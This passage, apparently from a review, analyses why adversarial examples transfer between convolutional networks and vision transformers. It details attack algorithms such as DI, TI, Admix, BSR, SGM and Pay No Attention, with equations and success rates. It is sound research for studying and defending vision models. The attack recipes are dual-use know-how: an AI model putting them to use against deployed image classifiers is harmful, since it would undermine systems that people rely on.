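The last row is the stricter test. In the random version, a little robust information can leak into the new labels. In the fixed version, every dog might be relabelled "cat", so a classifier that learned to recognise dogs by their ears and tails would misclassify dogs in the test set as cats. Yet the classifier reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the classes of unaltered images.

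Ilyas and colleagues then made the fixed version of the data set with a ResNet-50, trained five architectures on it, and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred to ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool. The theory predicts this if both results depend on how readily an architecture picks up the ResNet-50's non-robust features. But the result is a correlation over five architectures and one surrogate, from a study that predates the ViT. An architecture that resembled ResNet-50 for some other reason might also score high on both measures.

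Some adversarial examples do not come from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a classifier cannot learn from them. This fits their explanation that adversarial examples transfer because models share features, but it also means that an attack can succeed on a surrogate in ways that have nothing to do with the data.

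Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features extracted from a supervised classifier remain useful when a model learns in another way. They compared four learning paradigms: supervised learning, which uses labels; contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. They trained models on the extracted features under each paradigm, then added a simple linear classifier on top to measure what the models had learned.

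On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, supervised learning on non-robust features alone reached 65% of the accuracy it reached on natural images, compared with 14% for diffusion and 7% for contrastive learning. With robust features, the figures were 88%, 86% and 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one learning paradigm. This limits the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that non-robust features belong to the data, because how a model learns also affects which of them it can use.

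Li and colleagues then tested transfer on CIFAR-10. Examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between models trained under different paradigms. Li and colleagues write that paradigms matter much more than architectures, but their comparison can't support that for CNNs and ViTs, because all three supervised models are CNNs. The masked-image model was a small ViT and the diffusion model a U-Net (a convolutional network that outputs an image), so both the paradigm and the architecture changed. The cleanest comparison is between contrastive and supervised learning, because both used ResNets. It agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding that differences in training method sharply reduce transfer between ResNet-50s.

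Some of the difference between paradigms also comes from the attack's objective. In one test, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 78.5% accurate without an attack. Examples that maximised the contrastive training loss lowered its accuracy only to 70.3%. A simpler objective, pushing the model's representation of the image away from the original, lowered it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. So weak transfer can reflect a badly chosen objective as well as a difference in features.

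### High and low frequencies

The most specific version of the features theory for CNNs and ViTs concerns spatial frequency. Any image or perturbation is a sum of wave-like patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes and overall shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) proposed that ViTs rely less than CNNs on high-frequency patterns.

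They attacked each model directly with 40 steps of PGD, split the resulting perturbation into frequencies, and added only the lowest or only the highest frequencies to the image. The table shows accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
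| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d variant) | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

The two ViTs keep much more accuracy than the CNNs under high-frequency perturbations. The low-frequency filter keeps 2% of the frequency components and the high-frequency filter keeps 73%, so the figures can be compared within a column but not across a row.

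Putting a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 removes most of its resistance to high-frequency perturbations, even though the attention layers remain. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into 16-pixel patches like a ViT but mixes information between them without attention, and it is nearly as sensitive as the CNNs. So neither patches nor attention alone seems to be enough to give resistance. The plain ViTs were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, unlike the Mixer, but pretraining alone is not enough either. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images kept only 2.2% accuracy under the high-frequency perturbations.

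Shao and colleagues measured transfer separately, using FGSM with perturbation budgets of up to 0.1. Examples made on CNNs caused few errors on ViTs, while examples made on ViTs caused more errors on other models. Examples also transferred well between models of similar structure. Mahmood and colleagues found the same asymmetry between CNNs and ViTs on ImageNet. Shao and colleagues suggest that it arises because high-frequency patterns are specific to particular models. On this account, an attack on a CNN uses much of its budget on these patterns, which have little effect on a ViT, while an attack on a ViT has to rely on patterns that other models also use.

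They state this as an assumption, and the filtering experiment does not test it, because it tested each model on a filtered perturbation made on that same model. A test of transfer would filter the perturbation made on a CNN and check which part of it fools a ViT.

A more recent attack comes closer to such a test. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, computed the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the loss gradients of two models, and found 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. They interpret the two parts as texture and shape, since earlier research suggested that CNNs favour local textures and ViTs favour overall shapes. Their attack, Season, changes how an existing attack uses the surrogate's gradient:

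1. It blurs the gradient g with a small Gaussian filter to get a low-frequency part, g^L. The remainder, g^H = g − g^L, is the high-frequency part.
2. It rescales the two parts so that neither dominates, and accumulates separate momentum and a separate perturbation for each.
3. It multiplies the high-frequency gradient by 0.7, except at the 15% of pixels where the clean image's gradient is smallest. These are usually in the background.
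4. It removes from the high-frequency perturbation δ^H any component that lies along the low-frequency perturbation δ^L, by subtracting (⟨δ^H, δ^L⟩ / ‖δ^L‖²) · δ^L. Then it adds the two and clips the sum to the budget.

Wang, Gao and Xu tested Season's components separately by adding them to MI-FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Splitting the gradient alone raised success against ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9%, while success against ResNet-101 hardly changed (89.5% to 89.7%). Removing the overlap between the two parts of the gradient raised the ViT figure to 36.1%. This fits the frequency theory, because giving more weight to low frequencies helped against the ViT in particular. But Season also takes a step for each part at every iteration, so the total perturbation may be larger within the same budget. The experiment did not control for its size.

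Another comparison in the same paper counts against the simplest form of the theory. The TI-FGSM attack blurs the surrogate's gradient, which removes much of its high-frequency content. It fooled ViT-B/16 29.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as MI-FGSM, and fooled ResNet-101 less often than MI-FGSM did (75.2% against 90.4%). Reducing the high-frequency content did not by itself improve transfer to the ViT, although the two attacks may have differed in other ways.

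Season's overall gains also depend heavily on the attack it is added to. It raised success by 6.6 points on average over eight attacks and eight targets, but by only about one point when added to diverse inputs (DI), which resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient. With five CNN surrogates and two budgets, the change ranged from −0.6 to +3.6 points. All the surrogates were CNNs, so the results give no evidence about transfer from ViTs.

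### Interactions within the perturbation

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, looked at how the parts of a perturbation work together. They treat each part, such as the change to one pixel value, as a player in a cooperative game. For a set S of parts, the reward v(S) is the surrogate's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct class when only those parts are present. A part's contribution is its Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint reward among players:

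φ(i | Ω) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here Ω is the set of all n parts, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out part i. The result is the average gain from adding i, over all the orders in which the parts could join. The Shapley interaction index compares what two parts contribute together with what they contribute separately:

I(i, j) = φ(S_ij | Ω′) − [ φ(i | Ω without j) + φ(j | Ω without i) ]

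The first term treats i and j as a single player S_ij, present or absent together, and Ω′ is the set of players after this merger. Suppose a perturbation has only two parts. Either part alone raises the reward from 0 to 1, and both together raise it to 5, so their interaction is 5 − (1 + 1) = 3. A positive index means that the parts reinforce each other, and a negative index means that they interfere. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), a follow-up that extends the theory to more attacks, describes the positive case as "1+1>2".

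Computing the index for every pair would take far too long, but the average over all pairs has a simpler form:

mean I = 1/(n − 1) · meanᵢ [ v(Ω) − v(Ω without i) − v({i}) + v(∅) ]

Wang, Ren and colleagues report that perturbations with larger average interactions transfer less well. They generated perturbations of equal ℓ₂ size under a range of settings on two ResNets and two DenseNets, then tested each ResNet's perturbations on the DenseNets and each DenseNet's on the ResNets. Interaction on the surrogate correlated negatively with the rise in the target's wrong-class score. They also proved, for a simplified form of the attacks, that many steps produce on average at least as much interaction as one large step, and that momentum reduces interaction.

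To test whether the link was more than a correlation, they subtracted the average interaction from the loss that the attack maximises, measuring it over a 16 × 16 grid of image regions to limit computation. At ε = 16, success from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%, and most other pairs gained more than 10 percentage points. Success increased with the weight of the penalty. Perturbations optimised only to lower interactions, without a classification loss, still transferred moderately well. These results suggest that the index is not just a by-product of transfer, at least between CNNs.

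However, an earlier result on ViTs is hard to reconcile with the theory. The index depends only on the surrogate, so if an attack produces larger interactions, its examples should transfer worse to every target. Wei and colleagues found that the multi-step attack BIM transferred worse than FGSM from ViTs to CNNs but better from ViTs to other transformers. A single index value per perturbation cannot explain why the ranking of the two attacks changes with the target's family. The result may not contradict the proof, which covers raw gradient steps of roughly matched size, whereas BIM and FGSM use the sign of the gradient and limit the change to each pixel.

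### Overfitting to the surrogate

Wang, Ren and colleagues interpret large interactions as a sign of overfitting to the surrogate, which is also how Dong and colleagues explained BIM's poor transfer. On this view, the surrogate and the target may rely on much the same features, but the attack ends at a point where only the surrogate's loss is high. A better attack on the same surrogate could then close the gap. It could not do so if the models rely on different features, because even a perfect attack on the surrogate would leave the target's features largely untouched.

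Demontis and colleagues describe overfitting as how much the surrogate's loss would change if it were retrained on a fresh sample of the same data. A complex model has an irregular loss with many local peaks, and a peak that the attack finds may disappear after retraining. Simpler surrogates have more stable losses and typically transfer better. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) gives evidence that overfitting grows during the attack. After the first few iterations of BIM, the cosine similarity between the surrogate and target gradients kept falling. The overfitting and gradient alignment explanations are therefore compatible, since overfitting can make an attack lose the alignment it started with.

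Changing the surrogate instead of the attack can also improve transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusted a surrogate to agree more closely with other models. Ordinary PGD, which does not search for flat regions, then found perturbations that transferred better and lay where the loss was flatter. The surrogate's gradients shrank on clean images, on images with random noise and most of all on PGD examples. The flatter loss fits the overfitting explanation, but the adjusted surrogate may also have learned features closer to those of the other models.

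Awad and colleagues found that examples made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy more than examples made on ordinary ones, in both directions between CNNs and ViTs. They attribute this to the features that adversarial training produces. Ilyas and colleagues' theory would also explain it through features. Adversarial training discourages a model from using non-robust features, so an attack must alter robust ones that other models share. But a smoother surrogate loss would also improve transfer, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

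The Season paper allows a better test because it compares different attacks on one surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16, MI-FGSM fooled ViT-B/16 29.3% of the time and DI 53.4%. The surrogate's features were the same in both cases, so a large part of MI-FGSM's failure was due to the attack. Some researchers similarly attribute poor transfer from ViTs to weak attacks rather than weak features. Yet DI fooled ResNet-101 98.4% of the time, 45 points more than ViT-B/16, so better optimisation did not remove the difference between the families.

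In the ImageNet measurements by Mahmood and colleagues, adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 about twice as often as they fooled ResNet-50. Overfitting to ViT-B/16 alone cannot explain that difference. Overfitting to the ViT family could, but that would mean exploiting something that ViTs share and CNNs lack, which is the same as the features explanation.

### Predicting the asymmetry

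Few of the theories predict on their own that adversarial examples should transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. The table also lists the experiments that manipulated the proposed cause rather than only measuring a correlation.

| Explanation | Which direction should be easier? | Experiments that changed the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient alignment | Towards the family with larger gradients | Training networks to have misaligned gradients (CNNs only) |
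| Shared non-robust features | No prediction | None that measured transfer |
| Learning paradigm | No prediction | Supervised and contrastive training of ResNets |
| Frequency | ViT to CNN | Splitting a CNN's gradient by frequency, with CNN and ViT targets |
| Interactions | From the family whose perturbations interact less | Penalising interactions (CNNs only) |
| Overfitting | From the family that is harder to overfit | Changing the attack on a fixed CNN, with CNN and ViT targets |

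Gradient alignment predicts that attacks transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than the reverse, as observed, if CNNs have larger gradients relative to the change in output needed to alter their labels. There is indirect evidence that they do. Shao and colleagues ran direct PGD attacks at a budget of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, which left ViT-B/16 with 48.9% accuracy and the ResNet-50 variant with 28.2%, although their clean accuracies were within two points of each other. The linear approximation should be fairly accurate at this budget, so the gap suggests that the CNN has larger relative gradients. If so, it should also lose more accuracy to an equally well aligned transferred perturbation. To test whether the interaction and overfitting theories also predict this asymmetry, we would need comparable measurements for ViT and CNN surrogates, which the experiments above do not provide.

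Only the frequency theory explains the direction of better transfer by a difference between the families, so exceptions are hardest for it to explain. If ViTs generally avoided model-specific high-frequency patterns, their examples should transfer better to CNNs on every data set, but Mahmood and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-100. Frequency preferences might depend on the training data, or the poorly trained ResNets in that experiment might have behaved unusually. The reversal is easier to explain by gradient size, which is a property of each trained model and need not follow the family, but nobody in these studies measured the gradients of the CIFAR-100 models.

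## Transfer methods designed for convolutional networks

Most methods for improving transfer aim to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) extends the analogy with training, in which the adversarial image corresponds to a model's weights, the surrogate to the training data and the targets to the test data. Better optimisers and training on altered copies of the images help models generalise, and attackers can similarly smooth the gradient or alter the image before computing it. Other methods change the surrogate's backward pass or the loss.

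Researchers developed these methods on CNNs, usually as additions to MI-FGSM, and some rely on properties that ViTs lack. The attacker runs the method only on the surrogate, so a method that depends on convolution may work poorly on a ViT surrogate, but the examples it produces on a CNN surrogate may still fool a ViT.

### Changing the input

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Diverse Inputs (DI) on images 299 pixels wide. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack resized the current image to a random width of 299 to 329 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 330-pixel frame of zeros. It then computed the gradient with respect to the original pixels by backpropagating through these changes. Resizing and padding had already been used as a defence, because many adversarial examples stop working after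 them. A perturbation that still works should depend less on the exact position of each pixel. The paper also tested rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best.

DI requires only that the surrogate still recognises the altered image, which holds for both families. A CNN's filters can slide over a 330-pixel image, but a standard ViT has one position vector per patch and expects a fixed size. Jiang and Chen describe a version that avoids this problem by shrinking the image and padding it back to its original size. In a ViT this changes the contents of nearly every patch, so the copies should be at least as varied as they are for a CNN. Jiang and Chen also found that DI can reduce transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained, mainly because of the resizing.

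The Translation-Invariant method (TI) has a closer link to convolution. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, set out to raise the average loss over many shifted copies of the image:

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way, this would take 225 gradients per step. To avoid the cost, they assumed that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is nearly the same as at the original. The sum then reduces to blurring a single gradient with a kernel W made of the weights:

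x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y))

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution. In one dimension, suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +3, −1 and +2 and the kernel weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The blurred gradient of the middle pixel is 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.75, so the attack raises that pixel instead of lowering it.

Dong, Pang and colleagues tested the assumption by shifting 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and found that the average loss of four CNNs hardly changed. But a stable loss does not imply a stable gradient. If shifts never changed the loss, the average over shifts would equal the original loss, and its gradient would be the original gradient with no blur, so translation invariance alone cannot justify the kernel. The blur may help for another reason, such as removing high frequencies that are specific to the surrogate.

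Under either explanation, TI should work poorly with ViT surrogates. A ViT has no built-in translation invariance, because a shift of 16 pixels gives every patch a different position vector and a smaller shift changes what each patch contains. The 15 × 15 kernel that Dong, Pang and colleagues used against defended models also covers almost a whole 16 × 16 patch, so it would erase much of the detail that a ViT's gradient responds to. The blur might help when the target is a ViT, if ViTs rely less than CNNs on high frequencies, as Shao and colleagues proposed.

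The Scale-Invariant method (SI), from Lin and colleagues, scales the pixel values, not the size of the image. It averages the gradients from five copies, in which the values are multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16:

ḡ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(x′/2ⁱ, y),  i = 0, …, m − 1,  m = 5

Lin and colleagues fed scaled versions of 1,000 images to four CNNs and found that the average loss stayed nearly constant for scale factors between 0.1 and 1.3. SI's last copy, scaled by 0.0625, lies outside that range. They did not know why the loss was so stable and suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales the values between convolutional layers, might be responsible. This is doubtful, because batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages from training during classification, so it would not cancel a change to one image. Layer normalisation, which ViTs use, rescales each token by that token's own mean and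 spread. A ViT could therefore tolerate scaling at least as well as a CNN, and there is no obvious reason for SI to fail on ViTs.

Admix adds a faint copy of another image. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, started from mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels. Plain mixup barely improved transfer and cut success on the surrogate, Inception-v3, from 100% to 71.8%. They attributed the loss to the large share of the second image and to the mixed labels, so Admix keeps the original label and gives the second image x″ a small weight:

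x̃ = γ · (x′ + η · x″)

With η = 0.2, Admix draws three images from other classes at each step and combines each with the five scale factors of SI, giving 15 gradients. Setting η = 0 gives SI. Apart from tolerance to scaling, Admix requires only that a classifier can recognise the main object under a faint overlay, so it should also work with ViTs as source or target models.

Block shuffling and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, shuffles them, rotates each by up to 24 degrees and fills the gaps with zeros. It then averages the gradients of 20 such copies. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) motivate the method with heatmaps of the image regions that matter most to a classifier's decision. Adversarial examples from earlier attacks produced different heatmaps on different models, and shuffling changes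 the heatmap on a single model, so they expected averaging over shuffled copies to make the adversarial examples less specific to the surrogate. Shuffling alone and rotation alone both beat MI-FGSM, and the combination did best. These results support using both operations but do not test the heatmap explanation.

Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) also depends on how well the surrogate tolerates the altered images. Inception-v3 still classified about 86.8% of them correctly. Splitting the image into more than three blocks per side made transfer worse. A ViT would respond differently to shuffling than a CNN, because self-attention ignores token order and only the position vectors encode position. If the cuts fell on patch boundaries, shuffling would change only each patch's position vector, but rotation would still change the patch's contents. BSR should therefore run on a ViT, though the shuffled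 copies might vary its gradients less than they vary a CNN's.

### Smoothing the gradient

Variance tuning leaves the image alone and corrects the gradient with information from nearby points. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, define the gradient variance at an image x as

V(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(x + rᵢ, y) − ∇J(x, y)

where each rᵢ is random noise. Despite the name, this is a difference between two gradients, the average around x and the one at x itself. The attack adds the value from the previous step to the current gradient before applying momentum:

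gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇J(x′ₜ, y) + V(x′ₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇J(x′ₜ, y) + V(x′ₜ₋₁)‖₁

Suppose one pixel had a gradient of +4 at the previous step, while its average gradient across nearby noisy samples of the image was −1. Then V, the difference between the average and the pixel's own gradient, is −5. If the current gradient is +3, the corrected gradient is −2. The correction discounts a positive slope that existed only in a very small region. Wang and He used 20 samples with noise of up to 1.5ε, or 24 grey levels, so the samples extend beyond the perturbation budget.

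NI-FGSM, from Lin and colleagues, is a variant of momentum that takes less compute. It computes each gradient further along the accumulated direction, at x′ₜ + α · μ · gₜ. In Wang and He's tests, it raised the transfer success rate on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 51.7%, with Inception-v3 as the source model.

Other attacks look for flat maxima, which are wide regions where the surrogate's loss is high. The target's loss may peak in a slightly different place, so an example on a broad plateau is more likely to transfer than one on a narrow peak. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues describes several ways to find such regions. Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) searches for the small change to the current image that lowers the loss most, then raises the loss at that worst point. Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) also works on the worst nearby points, but it samples the neighbourhood and reuses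 gradients to save computation. Penalising Gradient Norm (PGN) favours points where the gradient is small.

A gradient penalty seems to need second derivatives, but an attack can approximate them. To maximise J − λ‖∇J‖₂, it has to follow

∇J − λ · Hv,  where v = ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂

and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, so a second gradient a short distance h away is enough:

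Hv ≈ [∇J(x + hv) − ∇J(x)] / h

These methods require a surrogate with usable gradients and a target whose loss resembles the surrogate's over a broad region. They don't depend on convolution, so they should also work on ViT surrogates.

### Reported results between CNNs

The original papers tested these attacks almost entirely on CNNs. In 2018, Xie and colleagues attacked Inception-v4 with examples made on Inception-v3 at ε = 15. BIM succeeded 14.8% of the time, BIM with DI 35.5%, and BIM with DI and momentum 63.9%. The table collects later results, from 2021 and 2023, for attacks that all use momentum, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and ten steps. The BSR row comes from the 2023 paper, the variance tuning row from Wang and He, and the rest from the *Admix* paper. Baselines that appear in more than one of these papers agree to within about 1.5 percentage points. The second column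 gives the number of gradients computed per step.

| Attack | Gradients | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 13.1 |
| TI | 1 | 48.8 | 39.5 | 24.8 |
| DI | 1 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 19.9 |
| SI | 5 | 69.4 | 62.7 | 32.5 |
| Variance tuning | 21 | 71.7 | 60.2 | 32.8 |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 39.0 |
| BSR | 20 | 96.2 | 90.5 | 55.0 |

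The stronger attacks also use more computation, so some of their advantage may come from averaging more gradients. DI is the exception, gaining about 20 points on ordinary CNNs with almost no extra computation. TI does worse than DI on ordinary targets but better on the adversarially trained one. Dong, Pang and colleagues explain this with class activation maps, which showed that ordinary CNNs relied on similar regions of an image, while defended models relied on different ones. They designed TI to make the perturbation less specific to the regions the surrogate relies on.

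### Changing the surrogate or the loss

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM), which *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) introduced, uses the two routes that gradients can take through a residual block. For a single block y = x + f(x), the derivative is

dy/dx = 1 + f′(x)

The 1 comes from the skip connection and f′(x) from the residual module. SGM multiplies the second term by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

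dy/dx → 1 + γ · f′(x)

If f′(x) = −1.4, the true derivative is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, but SGM with γ = 0.5 uses 1 − 0.7 = +0.3. If x were a pixel value and the loss rose with y, ordinary gradient ascent would lower the pixel, while SGM would raise it, which is the wrong direction for this surrogate. SGM allows such errors on the assumption that gradients through the skip connections are less specific to the surrogate.

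In a network of L blocks, where zᵢ is the output of block i, the effect multiplies:

∇ₓJ = (∂J/∂z_L) · Πᵢ (1 + γ · ∂fᵢ/∂zᵢ₋₁) · (∂z₀/∂x)

Here 1 is the identity matrix. With two blocks, the product expands to 1 + γ(f₁′ + f₂′) + γ²f₁′f₂′, so at γ = 0.5 the route through both residual modules has a quarter of its usual weight. Routes through many modules get almost no weight. *Skip Connections Matter* reports large gains against ten networks. A follow-up, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), attributes these gains to the architecture itself, because skip connections make highly transferable examples easy to generate.

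SGM requires the surrogate to have skip connections, but it doesn't require convolution, so it can run on a ViT but not on VGG, which has no skip connections. The target doesn't need them, because SGM modifies only the surrogate's gradients. In ViT-B, the longest gradient path passes through 24 residual modules, so at γ = 0.5 it would keep about one 17-millionth of its weight. In an attention module, SGM shrinks the gradients through the values and the attention weights by the same factor. If only one of them harms transfer, SGM can't suppress it without also suppressing the other.

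Linear backpropagation (LinBP) skips activation layers in the backward pass, as Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) summarise it in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Many CNNs use the activation max(0, z), whose derivative is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the ordinary gradient contains the product W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Skipping the activation leaves W₂W₁. The forward pass stays the same, so the loss is still the surrogate's true loss, but the gradient no longer depends directly on which units are active for that image.

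The MLPs in a ViT usually use the activation function GELU, a smooth approximation of max(0, z), which LinBP could skip in the same way. But LinBP does not skip the non-linear parts of self-attention, which are the softmax and the product of attention weights and values. It should therefore remove less of the surrogate-specific behaviour in a ViT than in a CNN.

Attention-guided methods replace or extend the classification loss. Here, "attention" means a heatmap of important image regions, not self-attention. The heatmap usually comes from Grad-CAM, which sums the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weighting each map by the average gradient of the class score. According to a 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, the Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA) adds a loss term that pushes the adversarial image's heatmap away from the original's. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA)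 works directly on the feature maps. It averages the gradients with respect to an intermediate layer over several randomly masked copies of the image to estimate which features matter, then suppresses the important ones.

Both methods assume that an intermediate layer is a grid of local features and that other models rely on similar regions. A ViT's patch tokens also form a grid, but because self-attention is global, a token's position is a less reliable indication of what it represents. In a ViT that classifies from the class token, the final patch tokens don't affect the prediction. Their gradients are therefore zero, and Grad-CAM on the last layer's output gives an empty map, so the attacker must choose an earlier layer. Of all the methods here, ATA probably needs the most adaptation for a ViT surrogate. With a CNN surrogate and a ViT target, ATA's success should depend on whether the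 regions important to the CNN also matter to the ViT.

### Perspective changes and transformer targets

The Perspective-Invariant Attack (PIA), from Liang and colleagues in 2026, distorts the image as if the camera had moved. It displaces the four corners by up to 0.3 of the image's width or height in each direction, then solves for the 3 × 3 matrix that maps the old corners to the new ones. Moving all four corners independently gives a full perspective change, with eight degrees of freedom. It almost never gives a simpler change, since the chance that the corners form a parallelogram is about 1.4 in 100,000 at this setting. PIA therefore deliberately samples simpler changes too, with three free corners with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.2, and a plain shift with probability 0.1. It averages the gradients of 20 distorted copies at each step.

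Liang and colleagues made examples on ResNet-50 at ε = 16 and tested them on CNNs and on four transformer-based models. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT | LeViT | ConViT | PiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 53.0 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 13.7 | 19.1 |
| TI | 59.8 | 31.6 | 29.0 | 18.9 | 25.7 |
| DI | 76.1 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 19.8 | 29.8 |
| BSR | 95.5 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 40.6 | 60.7 |
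| PIA | 98.1 | 60.0 | 81.9 | 54.3 | 69.3 |

Input changes developed for CNNs also help against transformers. But ViT remained much harder to fool than Inception-v3, by 32 points under MI-FGSM and 38 under PIA, even though PIA was already close to its maximum success rate on Inception-v3. TI beat DI on ViT but did worse than DI on Inception-v3, as expected if ViTs respond more to smooth perturbations. In the Season experiments, however, TI had no advantage over MI-FGSM against ViT-B/16, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

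The PIA paper also reports only 34.5% on ViT for a version labelled MI-PIA, which is apparently the same combination of momentum and perspective changes. This version may have used fewer copies, but the difference makes the size of PIA's advantage less certain.

In one ablation, Liang and colleagues restricted PIA to plain shifts. It fooled ViT 43.0% of the time and Inception-v3 92.8%, compared with 31.6% and 59.8% for TI. Real shifts therefore transferred much better than the blur TI uses to approximate them, but the comparison is confounded because PIA's shifts reach about 90 pixels and it uses 20 gradients per step. More flexible transformations helped only up to a point. Perspective changes with four free corners fooled ConViT 49.3% of the time, while two kinds of non-rigid warping, which have more degrees of freedom, fooled it 23.0% and 37.5% of the time.

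Attacks that search for good combinations of transformations succeed more often but need more computation. OPS, one such attack, fooled ViT 79.5% of the time, and 82.3% with PIA among its candidate transformations. It used 200 copies per step and took 6.3 seconds per image, against 0.74 seconds for PIA on the same graphics card. All the surrogates in these experiments were CNNs, so the results don't show how these methods perform with a ViT surrogate.

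## Skipping the attention gradient

Attacks that rely on properties of convolution do poorly when the surrogate is a ViT. Wei and colleagues ran several of them on four ViT surrogates. TI, which blurs the gradient, did worse than plain BIM against all eight transformer targets, and ATA, which attacks a heatmap of important image regions, had a success rate below 4% against every one. So they built an attack around self-attention, which CNNs lack, and called it Pay No Attention (PNA, AAAI 2022). PNA treats the attention weights as constants when it computes the surrogate's gradient, so it ignores how changing a pixel affects those weights.

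### The two parts of the derivative

An attention head outputs Z′ = A(ZW^V), where the attention weights A and the values ZW^V both depend on the tokens Z. The product rule separates the two effects of a small change dZ in the tokens:

dZ′ = A · d(ZW^V) + dA · (ZW^V)

The first term is the change in what each token contributes, with the weights held fixed. The second is the change in the weights, with the contributions held fixed. PNA sets dA to zero, which leaves

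dZ′ ≈ A · dZ · W^V

In code, this is a "stop gradient" operation on A in each layer. It needs no extra passes through the network and works with any gradient-based attack if the surrogate uses attention.

Like LinBP, PNA does not change the forward pass. At every step, the surrogate recomputes A from the current image and uses it for its prediction, so the loss is still the surrogate's true loss. But PNA simplifies the backward pass through the non-linear parts of self-attention, which LinBP leaves alone.

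Despite its name, PNA still sends gradient from one patch to another. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, with one row gᵢ per token. PNA passes back

Aᵀ G (W^V)ᵀ

so token j receives gradient from every token i, in proportion to the weight aᵢⱼ that token i gives it. An attack on a standard ViT could not work without this flow. The class token holds no information about the image when it enters the first layer, and it gathers that information only through attention. If an attack blocked the gradient through the whole attention module in every layer, the gradient would never leave the class token and reach the pixels.

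PNA discards the gradient through the attention scores, which are the numbers that the softmax turns into weights. For the score between tokens i and j, this gradient is

aᵢⱼ · ⟨gᵢ, vⱼ − z′ᵢ⟩

where vⱼ is the value vector of token j, z′ᵢ is the head's output for token i and the angle brackets are a dot product. It is positive when giving token j more weight would raise the loss. An ordinary attack passes this gradient on to the queries and keys, so it can raise the loss by redirecting the model's attention. PNA cannot aim for that, although its perturbations may redirect attention as a side effect.

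### A two-token example

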